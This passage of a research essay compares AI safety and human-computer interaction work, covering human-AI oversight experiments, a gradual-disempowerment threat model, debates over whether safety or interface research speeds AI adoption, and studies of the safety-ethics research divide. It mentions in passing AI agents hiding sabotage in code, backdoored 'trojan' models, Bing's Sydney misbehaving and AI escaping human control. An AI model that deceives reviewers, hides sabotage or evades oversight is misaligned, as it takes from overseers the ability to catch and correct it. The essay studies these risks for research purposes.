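Amplified oversight is Google DeepMind's term for scalable oversight in which AI helps the human supervisors. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested it in *Human-AI Complementarity* on judging whether factual statements by Google's Gemini model were accurate. "Complementarity" means that a person and an AI do better together than either does alone, which Bansal and colleagues had also looked for.

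Jain and colleagues used 1,918 sentences with known answers. An AI fact-checker judged 87.7% of them correctly. People working without help averaged 75.1%, or 80.6% when the researchers took a majority vote for each sentence. But on the 280 sentences where the AI had little confidence in its answer, people scored 71.3% and the AI 60.5%. The researchers therefore gave those sentences to people and let the AI decide the rest. The 280 sentences were 14.6% of the total, so the 10.8-point gain on them raised overall accuracy by about 1.6 percentage points, to 89.3%.

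They then tried nine ways of helping people with the difficult sentences, with about 72 participants for each. When the AI showed its verdict and reasoning, people did better if the verdict was right and worse if it was wrong, much as in the experiments on explanations. Showing only search results and quotations from websites worked best. People's accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI's verdict was right, and did not fall where it was wrong. The combined system reached 91.3% accuracy with a majority vote among people who saw this evidence.

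Some of that last gain may have come from practice, because the team had invited earlier participants back. In a later round, people working without help averaged 82.7%, and showing people the evidence no longer improved accuracy on the difficult sentences. The version that showed the AI's verdict, reasoning and confidence now made people less accurate. Jain and colleagues chose the cut-off for low confidence using the same sentences they reported results on, so the method might do less well on new ones.

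Later work suggests the benefit is hard to reproduce. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), combining human and AI judgements added only 0.4 percentage points to the AI's own accuracy. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on tasks that included spotting deception and unsafe plans by AI agents. People working alone were right and the AI was wrong on 12.7% of all items, so a perfect method of choosing between them would have raised accuracy from the AI's 65.3% to 78.0%. None of the methods they tried came close to this on average.

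People were less useful as a check on the AI when they had its help. On questions the AI got wrong, groups of three people working alone were right 36.7% of the time. When the AI offered them up to three candidate answers, they were right 20.6% of the time. People's overall accuracy hardly changed, because they did better on the questions the AI got right. Shi and colleagues note that their comparisons don't prove that the help caused the difference, but the pattern fits the earlier experiments.

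Jain and colleagues call fact-checking "an important safety problem" and describe amplified oversight as "fundamentally an HCI problem". Their first keyword is "HCI", and the paper appeared at FAccT 2026. Shi and colleagues worked within SPAR, a mentorship programme for AI safety research, with further funding from Coefficient Giving. These studies are alignment research because developers would use judgements like the participants' to train and test models. If people copy the AI's mistakes, the next model may learn them. The same experiment would have been ordinary HCI if a newspaper had commissioned it to help its fact-checkers.

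### From small losses to catastrophe

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, David Krueger and colleagues, describes how humanity could permanently lose control without any AI system rebelling. This route is slower than those in many other accounts of AI catastrophe, which involve a dramatic event such as an engineered epidemic or an AI system escaping control. Governments and companies serve people's interests partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI systems replaced people in most of these roles, institutions would have less reason to respond to what people wanted, and people would have less power to correct them. Competition would discourage any one company or country from limiting its use of AI. Losing influence in one area would also make it harder for people to keep it in others, since companies that no longer needed workers could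 use their wealth to influence governments that no longer needed taxpayers.

This argument could connect ordinary overreliance to catastrophic risk. A programmer who approves an agent's changes at a glance gives up a little influence over what the company's software does. That may be sensible, and so may a manager's decision to employ fewer reviewers because they rarely object. Jain and colleagues similarly argue for complementarity on the grounds that if AI alone always did better than people and AI together, organisations would have little reason to keep people involved in most decisions.

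But an experiment that lasts an afternoon can't establish that these losses add up to a catastrophe, because it can't show whether they last. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports that generative AI reduced both the time students spent on mathematics problems and the knowledge they retained, and that calculators and search engines had not reduced retention. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that the ability to oversee AI diminishes, partly because experienced developers take shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests. These shortcuts show that oversight is poor now, but not that it used to be better. By contrast, Jain's participants became more accurate with practice, and Dissanayake's participants fixed 28% of silent defects in the first half of the experiment and 51% in the second, after seeing their earlier results.

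*Waypoint* (2026) cites longer-term evidence that people who repeatedly review agents' code approve more of it and comment less. They may be growing complacent, or the agents may be making fewer mistakes. Researchers could tell the difference by planting similar errors in the same teams' work every few months for several years and recording how many the reviewers catch.

It also matters whether people make the same mistakes. If three reviewers each miss 40% of errors independently, all three will miss an error only 6.4% of the time (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4). If AI advice leads them all to miss the same ones, the figure is 40%, and adding reviewers doesn't lower it. The results of Shi and colleagues suggest that AI help makes people's errors more alike. Researchers don't yet know how much this happens across companies that rely on the same few models.

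The largest gap is between losing judgement and losing power, since someone can defer to an accurate AI system every day and still have the authority to switch it off. Evidence on this would have to come from real organisations. Researchers could study whether people who stop checking an AI's decisions later lose the right to overrule it, and whether companies that dismissed their reviewers hire them back after a serious failure. If companies usually do hire them back, the losses are reversible and the case for catastrophe is much weaker.

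### What best predicts the label

The four cases can be compared by method, severity of outcome, institution, and threat model (an account of what could cause serious harm and how). This comparison covers only a few studies, chosen because their labels were debatable, so it can't show how often each criterion would work across the whole literature.

| Kind of study | What researchers measured | Main threat model | Who did the work | Label |
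|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overreliance | Wrong answers and missed defects | People accept ordinary AI mistakes | Universities, Microsoft Research and the Allen Institute | HCI |
| Sycophancy and emotional reliance | Trust, loneliness and willingness to repair a conflict | Chatbots damage users' health or relationships | Universities and OpenAI | Present-day harm; at OpenAI, product and then partly safety |
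| Novices in a laboratory | Completed laboratory tasks | A beginner makes a dangerous virus | Active Site and METR | AI safety |
| Checking AI work | Errors that people caught or missed | People can no longer supervise stronger AI | Google DeepMind and a safety mentorship programme | AI safety, and also HCI |

A study's method is the worst predictor of its label. All four cases include experiments in which researchers varied the AI or the help people got from it and measured the results. Bansal and Jain asked nearly the same question and found a similar problem with showing people the AI's reasoning. Procedures differed, but not neatly by label. For example, Shi and colleagues and Hong and colleagues both did safety research, but only Hong and colleagues obtained an ethics review, and Shi and colleagues list the lack of one as a limitation.

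The severity of the harm that researchers observe poorly predicts a study's label. Nobody suffers when a student fails to grow cells in a laboratory, but a person who won't make up with a friend after talking to a chatbot may lose the friendship. The severity of the worst harm that researchers fear predicts the label better, but they need a threat model to explain how that harm could come about.

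The institution that produced a study explains its label better, since organisations concerned with advanced AI produced most of the work labelled safety. But it doesn't explain why OpenAI described one fault first as a product problem and later as partly a safety problem, or why a team at Google DeepMind listed HCI first among its keywords.

Threat model fits these cases best. It distinguishes Hong's trial from a study of laboratory training, and Jain's experiment from research for a newspaper. It also fits OpenAI's change of language, which came with a fuller description of how the model could hurt people. But threat model and institution are hard to separate with so few cases, because organisations that worry about catastrophe tend to employ and fund researchers who share that worry. A better test would include HCI laboratories that study sabotage and safety institutes that study everyday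 mistakes.

A study's threat model is also a poor guide to how much its experiment can teach anyone about the threat. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't establish how people would fare with AI systems much more capable than themselves. Dissanayake and colleagues make no claims about catastrophe, but watched people miss hidden defects in code that an agent had written. Someone worried about sabotage could learn at least as much from those 71 tasks as from 1,918 sentences by Gemini.

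## The argument that better human-AI collaboration speeds adoption

A study can address a serious threat and still leave the world more dangerous. People use a tool more when it works well for them, so research that improves collaboration between people and AI may speed the adoption of AI, and fast adoption may be dangerous in itself. Safety researchers have mostly raised this worry about neighbouring work, such as training AI systems on human preferences. Applied to human-AI interaction, the argument has four premises:

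1. Interaction research makes AI systems more useful, or makes people trust them more.
2. People and companies then use AI more, and investors put more money into it.
3. Wider or earlier use raises catastrophic risk.
4. The research does not improve safety enough to make up for this.

If all four are true, the new review screen in the programmer experiment could work as designed and still do harm. Programmers would catch more missing permission checks, which would reassure companies enough to let agents edit much more code.

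### Exposure, preparation and replacement

The premises don't specify how adoption raises the risk. According to the exposure argument, every use of an AI system is another chance for a disaster, so a system that is safer per use can still do more harm in total if it is used more. Economists call the general pattern risk compensation. *Notes on risk compensation* (Trammell, 2024) gives the example of a 1975 study in which Sam Peltzman found that drivers largely cancelled out the benefit of safer cars by driving more dangerously. Riskier behaviour can offset some or all of a safety improvement, or even outweigh it.

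According to the preparation argument, if good interfaces bring powerful AI into wide use a year early, governments have a year less to agree on rules and alignment researchers have a year less to work. Sales also pay for the next, stronger model. Good interfaces may also weaken the motive to prepare by reducing visible failures. *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium* compares safety effort to a thermostat, because people put in more effort when they see warning signs and less once that effort has reduced the signs.

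The replacement argument is that companies would pay for interaction research anyway, because it sells products, so a donor who cares about catastrophe should spend the money elsewhere. This argument doesn't imply that the research is harmful. It also weakens the claim that the research does harm by speeding adoption. If a company would have built the same review screen in the same month, the university group that published the design first did not speed up adoption.

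### Critch's scores

Critch (2020), in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, used both the preparation argument and the replacement argument when he gave ten research areas scores out of 10 for helpfulness, educational value and neglect. Helpfulness is an area's likely effect on existential safety. Educational value is how much someone worried about existential risk would learn by working in the area. Neglect compares an area's technical progress with what Critch thought necessary, and the last neglect score for each area is a forecast. He called all the scores "entirely subjective".

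| Research area | Helpfulness | Educational value | Neglect in 2015, 2020, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness to unfamiliar conditions | 1 | 4 | 5, 3, 1 |
| Preference learning | 1 | 4 | 5, 1, 0 |
| Training several AI systems that interact | 2 | 6 | 5, 4, 0 |
| Agent foundations (theory of decision-making) | 3 | 8 | 9, 8, 7 |
| Side-effect minimisation | 4 | 4 | 6, 5, 4 |
| Human-robot interaction | 6 | 7 | 5, 4, 3 |
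| Fairness | 6 | 5 | 7, 3, 2 |
| Computational social choice (algorithms for group decisions) | 7 | 7 | 7, 5, 4 |
| Interpretability | 8 | 6 | 8, 6, 2 |
| Accountability | 8 | 3 | 8, 7, 5 |

Preference learning means learning what people want in a form that can guide an AI system. Critch gave it a score of 1 because he expected companies to use it mainly to model consumers just well enough to make products they would want to use or advertisements they would click on. He took the same view of alignment research in general, arguing that progress on it hastens the deployment of powerful systems and leaves society less time to establish international treaties on their use.

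Human-robot interaction, which does not always involve physical robots, is the closest of the ten areas to human-AI interaction. Critch gave it a score of 6. He thought the world would be better off if most AI researchers moved into the area, because they would have to think more often about real people and their desires, values and vulnerabilities. He put the chance of such a shift above 1% if, say, 100 more researchers made it their goal. His main reservation was that some research in the area helps machines deceive people, and he had seen work with that aim. He doubted that his readers would contribute to such work.

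Critch scored preference learning by what companies would do with the results, but he scored human-robot interaction mostly by how the work would change the researchers. A robot that is easy to work with will also sell sooner, and he did not count that against the area. The two areas overlap, since a robot can learn a person's preferences from how the person corrects its movements. His reason for scoring human-robot interaction higher applies best to AI researchers who change fields. HCI researchers already think about real people, so another HCI paper brings little of the benefit he had in mind.

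Critch's general account of useful research is more favourable to HCI. He thought technical work could help most by showing that future demands on AI companies are feasible. A company can easily dismiss a proposed rule as impossible if the necessary methods are ten years away, but not if somebody has already published them. The programmer experiment could do this by showing that separate review of sensitive edits is practical, which would support a rule requiring it. In the comments, Koen Holtman, who had worked for a medical equipment company, doubted that regulators need to wait for such advances. Regulators already make medical equipment companies document their development and testing, and could ask the same of AI companies now.

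### Replies in the comments

Paul Christiano, who had worked on alignment at OpenAI, questioned Critch's account of how companies decide when to release a system. In that account, a company releases a product once it reaches a fixed level of reliability, so reliability research changes the release date but doesn't make the released product more reliable. Christiano found it more plausible that companies weigh several qualities together. He was discussing robustness research, but the point also applies to interfaces.

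Suppose a company will release a coding agent once its reliability and speed scores total 100 points. The agent now has 60 for reliability and 30 for speed. If researchers add 10 points of reliability, the company releases the agent at 70 and 30. Without them, the company would release it later, at 60 and 40, after its engineers had raised the speed. The research brings the release forward, but customers also get a more reliable agent.

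Critch answered that reliability matters so much in these decisions that he could roughly treat it as the only factor. But he also said he was not telling people to fear robustness research because it "shortens timelines". He thought only that it did little directly for humanity's long-term fate, so his score of 1 indicates low value rather than harm.

Other commenters doubted that companies' own standards would be high enough. Nisan would have accepted Critch's claim about alignment if any product that passed internal review and didn't immediately attract lawsuits was also safe enough not to end the world, but didn't think that was the case. If customers will buy systems that are still dangerous, research that makes those systems safer than customers require has value even if it also helps sales. Daniel Filan made the related point that alignment may be necessary for existential safety but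 not sufficient.

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, argued that companies would need something close to preference learning to meet the demands Critch wanted to encourage. For instance, if a government required that chatbots almost never deceive people into thinking they are human, developers would have to train a system on examples of what does and doesn't count as deception. Vanessa Kosoy thought the right priorities depended on how quickly progress would come in AI capabilities, in aligning single systems and in aligning AI with society as a whole. Christiano similarly suspected that most of the disagreement came from different estimates of how large the various risks were. The commenters offered few such estimates, so the exchange didn't settle the matter.

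### Capabilities externalities and a checklist

A capabilities externality is an increase in the general power or usefulness of AI as a side effect of safety research. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) compare two researchers who improve a model. One raises its score on a safety test without changing its general abilities, while the other raises both. The second researcher's effect on overall safety is unclear, because a more intelligent model can avoid mistakes but can also do more damage. Hendrycks and Mazeika ask researchers to measure both effects and show that safety improves relative to capabilities. They are wary of training models on people's preferences about ordinary tasks because "users prefer smarter models".

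The new review screen would do very well on this test because it leaves the coding agent unchanged, so the agent's scores on tests of general ability can't rise. But the adoption argument is about how widely a model is used, and a model can spread to many more offices without becoming more capable. Researchers who report only capabilities externalities, measured this way, would miss the effect that critics of better collaboration have in mind.

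Their checklist, which they call an x-risk sheet, comes closer. On it, researchers describe how their work might reduce existential risk, what disaster it could help prevent, and how it might hasten dangerous AI. The sheet also has boxes to tick, including one for approaches that depend heavily on expert supervision or human reliability, which a study of human reviewers would usually have to tick. Hendrycks and Mazeika say no single answer decides whether the work is relevant to existential risk.

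In one example, they fill in the sheet for a method of finding trojans, hidden behaviours that an attacker has planted in a model. They concede that reliable detection could make armed forces trust AI more and so increase the risk of AI weapons. This is the adoption argument applied to a technical safety tool. They reply that armed forces have strong reasons to build such weapons anyway, and that the benefit of stopping attackers from taking control of AI systems outweighs the added risk. They also consider the objection that safety work creates a false sense of safety and leads to earlier deployment. They answer briefly that many companies lacked credible safety efforts at the time, but that researchers should watch for the problem in future.

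*The Expertise Problem* (Daniels-Koch and Freedman, 2022) includes a completed sheet for research much closer to HCI. It studies reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of an AI system's outputs, a second model learns to predict their choices, and developers use its predictions to train the system further. Standard methods treat everyone's comparisons as equally reliable. Daniels-Koch and Freedman simulated four teachers, each of whom knew about a different part of a task. When they sent each question to the teacher who knew most about it, a simulated walking robot's average final score rose from 259 to 890. The equivalent for the online shop would be sending permission edits to a security specialist.

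On the sheet, they say better use of expertise could prevent disasters in fields such as nuclear engineering, where only specialists can recognise a mistake. In answer to the question about hastening risk, they write that training on human feedback has already made language models much more capable, and that further improvements might do the same. These improvements might also reduce the skill needed to train a model, including for people who want to misuse it. They expect the overall effect to be good but are uncertain. They also think their result is unlikely to change the mind of anyone with strong views about human-feedback training in general. The checklist makes researchers state the possible harm but doesn't measure its size.

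### When more use outweighs fewer errors

Hendrycks and Mazeika describe risk as a combination of hazard, exposure and vulnerability. A better review interface reduces vulnerability, but wider use increases exposure. In a simple hypothetical case, exposure and vulnerability can be multiplied.

Suppose a company gives its coding agent 100 tasks a month and reviewers miss a serious error in 2% of them, so the company should expect two missed errors a month. A new interface halves that rate to 1%, which leads the company to give the agent 250 tasks a month. It should now expect 2.5 missed errors. Halving the rate allows use to double to 200 tasks before the expected total exceeds two. Cutting the rate by four-fifths would allow use to grow fivefold.

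This calculation assumes that the interface caused all the growth and that the extra 150 tasks would otherwise have produced no errors. Changing either assumption can reverse the result.

| Assumption | Expected errors without the interface | Expected errors with it |
|---|---|---|
| The interface caused all the growth, and the extra tasks carried no earlier risk | 100 × 2% = 2 | 250 × 1% = 2.5 |
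| The company would have reached 230 tasks anyway | 230 × 2% = 4.6 | 250 × 1% = 2.5 |
| People did the other 150 tasks and made serious errors in 1% of them | (100 × 2%) + (150 × 1%) = 3.5 | 250 × 1% = 2.5 |

If use would have reached 230 tasks anyway, the interface adds only 20 tasks while making all 250 safer. If people previously did the extra tasks themselves, the interface reduces total errors as long as their rate of serious errors was above one in 300 tasks. The adoption argument holds only if the interface itself causes much of the growth and the extra work was previously done more safely or not at all.

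More severe errors could reverse this result. A company that trusts its reviewers more might move the agent from the shop's product descriptions to its payment system, where each error does more harm. Even a very small chance of catastrophe per use matters when there are many uses. Critch calculates that being just 55% sure that a million operations will all be safe requires being about 99.99994% sure of each. Halving the chance of disaster per operation doesn't lower the overall risk if the number of operations more than doubles.

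How much more risk companies take when AI becomes safer probably varies. In a 2024 reply to a comment, Trammell suggested that safety concerns were not yet holding developers back much, so making AI safer would not yet lead them to take many more risks. He expected the effect to grow if developers could build systems with enormous benefits and large dangers, because fear of the dangers would then be what restrained them. AI has become much more capable since then, so the effect may be stronger now.

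Researchers could measure part of the effect on adoption directly by letting participants in the programmer experiment decide how many tasks to give the agent after using each screen. This would show how the screen affects both the error rate and how much participants use the agent, though not what a whole company would do.

### Usefulness, trust and actual use

The technology acceptance model, which Fred Davis developed in the 1980s, supports the link between usefulness and adoption. Under this model, people's willingness to use a system depends mainly on whether they think it will help them do their job and how easy they think it is to use. In 1989 Davis tested questionnaires about these beliefs on 152 people and four computer programs. Perceived usefulness had a correlation of 0.63 with people's reported use of a program and 0.85 with their expected use. Perceived ease of use had correlations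 of 0.45 and 0.59. His analysis suggested that ease of use affected use largely by making programs seem more useful.

These results make the second premise plausible, but they are correlations in what people reported about office software, so they don't show how much a better AI interface would increase use. The model also describes people who can choose whether to use a tool. Where an employer requires a coding agent, the manager's beliefs may matter more than the programmer's.

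People can also be wrong about whether AI helps them. In a 2025 trial by METR, 16 experienced open-source developers completed 246 tasks, each randomly assigned to allow or prohibit AI. They took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. The tools dated from early 2025, so the slowdown is weak evidence about current ones, but the developers' mistake shows that people may keep using AI that isn't helping them. Interaction research that corrected such beliefs could reduce adoption.

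The first premise also depends on researchers knowing how to make people and AI work well together. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. The combinations fell short on decision tasks and did better on tasks that involved creating something. Explanations and confidence scores, two of the features that researchers had studied most, made no significant difference. The experiments were published between 2020 and mid-2023, but the newer fact-checking and oversight studies described earlier found at most small gains from combining people's judgements with an AI's.

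Companies may still have reason to adopt AI. Vaccaro and colleagues also found that people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, and a company may care most about whether its existing staff improve. But where an AI system does better alone, the alternative to collaboration may be full automation. Better collaboration could then leave the total use of AI about the same while keeping a person involved who can object. Critics of interaction research therefore need to specify whether they are comparing collaboration with full automation or with people working without AI.

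### The dispute over human feedback and ChatGPT

The best-documented argument that safety research speeds adoption concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Paul Christiano helped develop the method at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020 as a first step towards aligning stronger systems. In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, which was trained with RLHF and became very popular. Critics asked whether alignment researchers had started a commercial race.

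Christiano defended the work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He argued that researchers need to try simple solutions before they can study how those solutions fail, and that more ambitious methods of supervising AI use the same components. He thought companies would have developed RLHF anyway once it became profitable, and that training models to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. He thought it unwise to slow AI down by keeping it bad at doing what people want, because people would underestimate what AI could do and progress would be more abrupt when they found out.

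Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disagreed in the comments. He said RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, OpenAI's earlier language model, which had attracted far less attention. He estimated that ChatGPT's effect on AI progress was comparable to $10 billion of extra investment, partly because it set off a race between Google and Microsoft. He doubted that anyone else would have done the same soon, since no other capabilities-focused lab had built its own RLHF system.

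Christiano replied that the underlying model had also improved and that other changes mattered more. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to talk directly with users, whereas it had offered the earlier models mainly to software developers. It had also made ChatGPT much easier to try, and many people were discovering for the first time how good language models had become. Another commenter gave most of the credit to a free, convenient chat interface. Someone else had tried conversing with an earlier model and found ChatGPT clearly better, so convenience was probably not the whole explanation.

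This defence of RLHF is awkward for human-AI interaction research. If ChatGPT spread because people found it easy to talk to, then interaction design caused at least some of the adoption that critics blamed on alignment research. The design was simple, and a company made it for its own product, so this case does not show that published HCI research had a similar effect. But it is evidence that an interface can greatly increase the use of AI.

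Habryka guessed that total investment in AI in 2023 was between $200 billion and $500 billion, so $10 billion would be an increase of 2–5%. Christiano was willing to accept that increase, and guessed that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed artificial general intelligence by one to four weeks. Habryka's guess was closer to 8 to 16 weeks, because he thought the new money was aimed more directly at building such a system. He also worried that more competitors would make regulation harder. These estimates are for the release of ChatGPT, for which RLHF was only partly responsible.

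Evidence from other products was inconclusive. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, behaved so badly in early 2023 that Habryka called it "economically unviable". It had reportedly been trained without RLHF, which would suggest that RLHF was commercially important. Another participant thought Microsoft had done the alternative training poorly, because other models trained without RLHF did not repeat themselves as Sydney did. Comparisons between two earlier OpenAI models had a similar problem, since OpenAI might have changed the data as well as the training method.

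One commenter also made a good objection to the argument that companies would have done the work anyway. If that is true, the commenter wrote, the alignment researchers' contribution must have been neutral. The reply was that doing something sooner, or differently, still matters. By the same reasoning, researchers who say their work helped alignment by arriving early must accept that it may also have helped sales.

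### Friction and distrust

Some designs from interaction research make AI less pleasant to use. In a 2021 study, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested designs that made people think before accepting an AI's advice, for example by asking for their own decision first. These designs reduced overreliance more than simple explanations did, but people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most. Under the technology acceptance model, such designs should slow adoption, if they affect it at all. The review screen that made programmers retype every sensitive line would probably have the same effect.

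Other studies reduce trust in AI by showing that people trusted it too much. A manager who reads that half of the reviewers approved a dangerous change might keep an agent away from the billing code. The programmer experiment's results for the ordinary screen could therefore discourage use, while its results for the new screen could encourage it. Which effect was larger would depend on whether companies could easily copy the new screen.

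Adding friction doesn't always reduce total use. A company may allow agents into its payment system only because a strict approval step exists, just as a bank may offer larger online transfers once it has a second security check. A display that accurately shows when an AI is likely to be wrong could make people trust the AI less on hard tasks and more on easy ones. If most tasks are easy, total use would rise, but this might still be an improvement because the added tasks would be those on which the AI is least likely to fail. The first premise is therefore true of only some interaction research, and a study's label isn't enough to tell whether it applies.

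### The same charge against alignment and interpretability

A model that reliably does what its user wants is a better product, so the adoption argument counts against alignment at least as much as against interface design. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, accepts this conclusion. He thinks the main danger of superhuman AI is the power it would give people, such as the ability to engineer a virus, whether or not the AI escapes control. He argues that much alignment work speeds progress towards those capabilities without making the world less vulnerable to them. Developers can also reuse methods for building safe systems to build less safe ones.

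Interpretability has the same problem. Critch gave it 8 out of 10 but expected companies to use it to speed up their work, and thought it would become a crucial bottleneck in product development. He said he might lose enthusiasm if commercial or military aims took over the field. Hendrycks and a co-author warn that detecting when a model lies could uncover hidden knowledge and help developers draw out more advanced abilities. People apply the argument selectively if they reject interaction research because it is commercially useful but accept alignment and interpretability without the same test.

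Safety research in other industries also makes products more attractive. As airliners became much safer, passenger numbers multiplied, yet annual deaths fell. Few people would conclude that crash investigators did harm. The comparison is limited because airlines and regulators could learn from each crash and try again, which would be impossible after a permanent loss of human control.

*Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems* (Dai, 2025) applies the argument more strongly to some safety work than to other safety work. Some problems are legible, meaning that company leaders and policymakers can see and understand them. If leaders will not deploy a system until they think these problems are solved, solving them brings deployment forward. Leaders may, however, deploy a system without noticing its illegible problems. Dai concludes that work on very legible problems has low or even negative value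 for reducing existential risk.

Leaked invoices are a highly legible problem because customers complain about them, while sabotage that an agent hides in code reviewers find reassuring is much less legible. Dai's distinction would therefore favour a version of the programmer experiment about concealed errors and, equally, alignment research on hidden failures over research that makes chatbots more polite. But this reasoning assumes that leaders delay a release until the problems they can see are solved. If competition pushes a company to release a system despite problems everyone can see, solving those problems makes the release safer without bringing it forward much.

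### How much one study can matter

Few individual studies can affect adoption much. Christiano guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 put him among the 100 people who had most accelerated AI progress, and that it brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. A typical HCI experiment has far less influence. Even if a whole year of HCI research brought dangerous AI forward by a week, that would average about 78 seconds for each of the 7,743 papers submitted to CHI 2027.

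A paper's effect on adoption is small, but its contribution to safety is usually small too, so deciding whether the study is justified requires comparing the two. Widespread adoption shifts this comparison in the study's favor. ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users in January 2023, two months after its release, and AI is far more widely used in late 2026. An interface that reduces missed errors can now help a very large number of existing users, while the additional users it attracts are a small share of the total. This is close to the case in which the company would have reached 230 tasks anyway.

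The adoption argument remains strongest where the users are AI developers. If a better review screen lets each programmer at an AI company supervise ten agents instead of two, the company may build its next model sooner, even if the public buys nothing more. But undetected sabotage would also be most dangerous at these companies, because the agents may be writing the code that trains or monitors their successors. Researchers who design tools for these companies therefore have the most reason to measure both how much faster the work goes and how many errors reviewers catch.

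## How far apart the communities are, and why

Two large studies of published papers measure the gap between AI safety and AI ethics, and a survey records what researchers in both fields think of research with human participants. All three are relevant to human-AI interaction, but none directly measures the gap between AI safety and HCI. Some of their main figures also show less than they first appear to.

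### Who writes papers with whom

For *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. Nine of the conferences cover machine learning, language processing or AI in general. The others are FAccT, AIES and SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. Roytburg and Miller kept the papers that matched at least one of their 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to discard those mainly about something else. That left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

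They scored each paper by the fraction of its keywords that were about safety. A paper with three safety keywords and one ethics keyword would score 0.75. They called a paper pure safety if it scored 1, pure ethics if it scored 0, and mixed if it scored in between. Only 9.5% of the papers were mixed. They scored each author by combining the scores of the author's papers.

Roytburg and Miller measured homophily, the tendency of people to associate with others like themselves, among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers in the collection. They linked every pair who had written a paper together. In 83.1% of the links, both authors were on the same side, either safety or ethics.

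By Roytburg and Miller's own count, however, 51% of these repeat authors were mixed, 27% were pure safety authors and 22% were pure ethics authors. The 83.1% must include mixed authors, although the paper describes it as collaborations between people who work exclusively on one side. Anyone who has written a paper with a pure safety author has at least one safety keyword, and so can't be a pure ethics author. Counting only pure authors would therefore have produced no links between the two sides at all. The mixed authors were presumably assigned to the side that supplied more of their keywords, so the figure shows that people who lean towards safety mostly write with others who lean the same way.

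Part of this result comes from the method. Co-authors share at least one paper, and its keywords count towards both of their scores. If two people have each published two papers and wrote one of them together, half of each person's record is the same. Roytburg and Miller compared their figure with networks in which they had shuffled the authors' labels, and found that chance could not explain it. But shuffling also breaks the connection between a shared paper and its authors' labels, so the comparison can't separate a preference for co-authors from one's own side from the effect of sharing a paper. Classifying each pair by the papers they wrote separately would be better.

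The 51% is also hard to interpret, because one stray keyword is enough for an author to count as mixed. If every paper had a 9.5% chance of being mixed, an author with ten papers would have a 63% chance of having at least one mixed paper, even with no particular interest in the other field. The figure is evidence that many researchers use both vocabularies, but not that half of them work seriously on both subjects.

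The keywords are especially unreliable for classifying research on human-AI interaction. The safety list includes "scalable oversight" and "human feedback", while the ethics list includes "human-in-the-loop" and "meaningful human control". A paper on the programmer experiment could therefore count as pure ethics if the researchers called the review "human-in-the-loop", or as pure safety if they called it "scalable oversight". The instructions to the language model define safety research as work on technical challenges and ethics research as work on AI's societal, moral and philosophical implications. A study of whether programmers notice a missing line of code does not clearly fit either definition, so the paper might also drop out of the collection.

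Roytburg and Miller also report that contact between the two sides depends on a few people. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest routes between safety authors and ethics authors. Shuffling the safety and ethics labels lowered this figure only to 52.9%, so most of the concentration is a feature of the whole network. Chains of five or fewer collaborations connected 16.9% of safety-ethics pairs, modestly below the 21.5% expected by chance. The figure was 23.6% for pairs of safety authors and only 15.0% for pairs of ethics authors, so by this measure ethics authors were slightly closer to safety authors than to one another.

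### Papers that don't discuss the other field

Researchers can learn from each other without writing papers together, so it also matters whether they discuss each other's ideas. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared 1,775 papers from FAccT and AIES with 1,780 safety papers, which they took from an earlier collection and from the websites of 35 laboratories and researchers. They had a language model rate each paper from 1 to 4 on two scales. Engagement is how far a paper discusses the other field's positions or the tensions between the fields. Integration is how far it combines the two fields' concepts, methods or problems. Counting scores of 3 and 4 as high gives four modes, one for each combination of high and low scores on the two scales.

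| Mode | Engagement | Integration | What researchers do | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | Reject or try to discredit the other field's approach | 32 |
| Disengagement | Low | Low | Work within their own field | 3,373 |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | Low | High | Include both fields' concerns without examining their disagreements | 72 |
| Critical bridging | High | High | Examine the disagreements and look for shared problems | 59 |

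Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh classify 95.4% of the papers with available full text as disengaged. They define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage with the substance of the tensions between AI ethics and AI safety, but their scores don't measure intent. A paper gets the lowest engagement score if it never mentions the other field, which was true of about 75% of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers. A paper that cites the other field only in passing also counts as disengaged.

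When a specialised paper doesn't discuss another community's concerns, that is weak evidence that the two communities are far apart. Someone who tests whether a hiring program rejects qualified women has no need to discuss whether a future system might resist being shut down. Interpreting the 95.4% requires the same figure for two fields that everybody agrees are close. For instance, researchers could count how many interpretability papers discuss the positions of people who study malicious use. If 90% of the interpretability papers were also "disengaged", the gap between safety and ethics would look fairly ordinary.

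The programmer experiment would probably count as disengaged too. If the researchers published it at FAccT and cited two papers on scalable oversight as related work, it would earn a 2 for engagement and a low score for integration. If they added a section arguing that a missed permission check is both an accountability problem and an oversight problem, the integration score could rise to 3 and the paper would move to compartmentalized coexistence, even though the experiment would be no more useful to either field.

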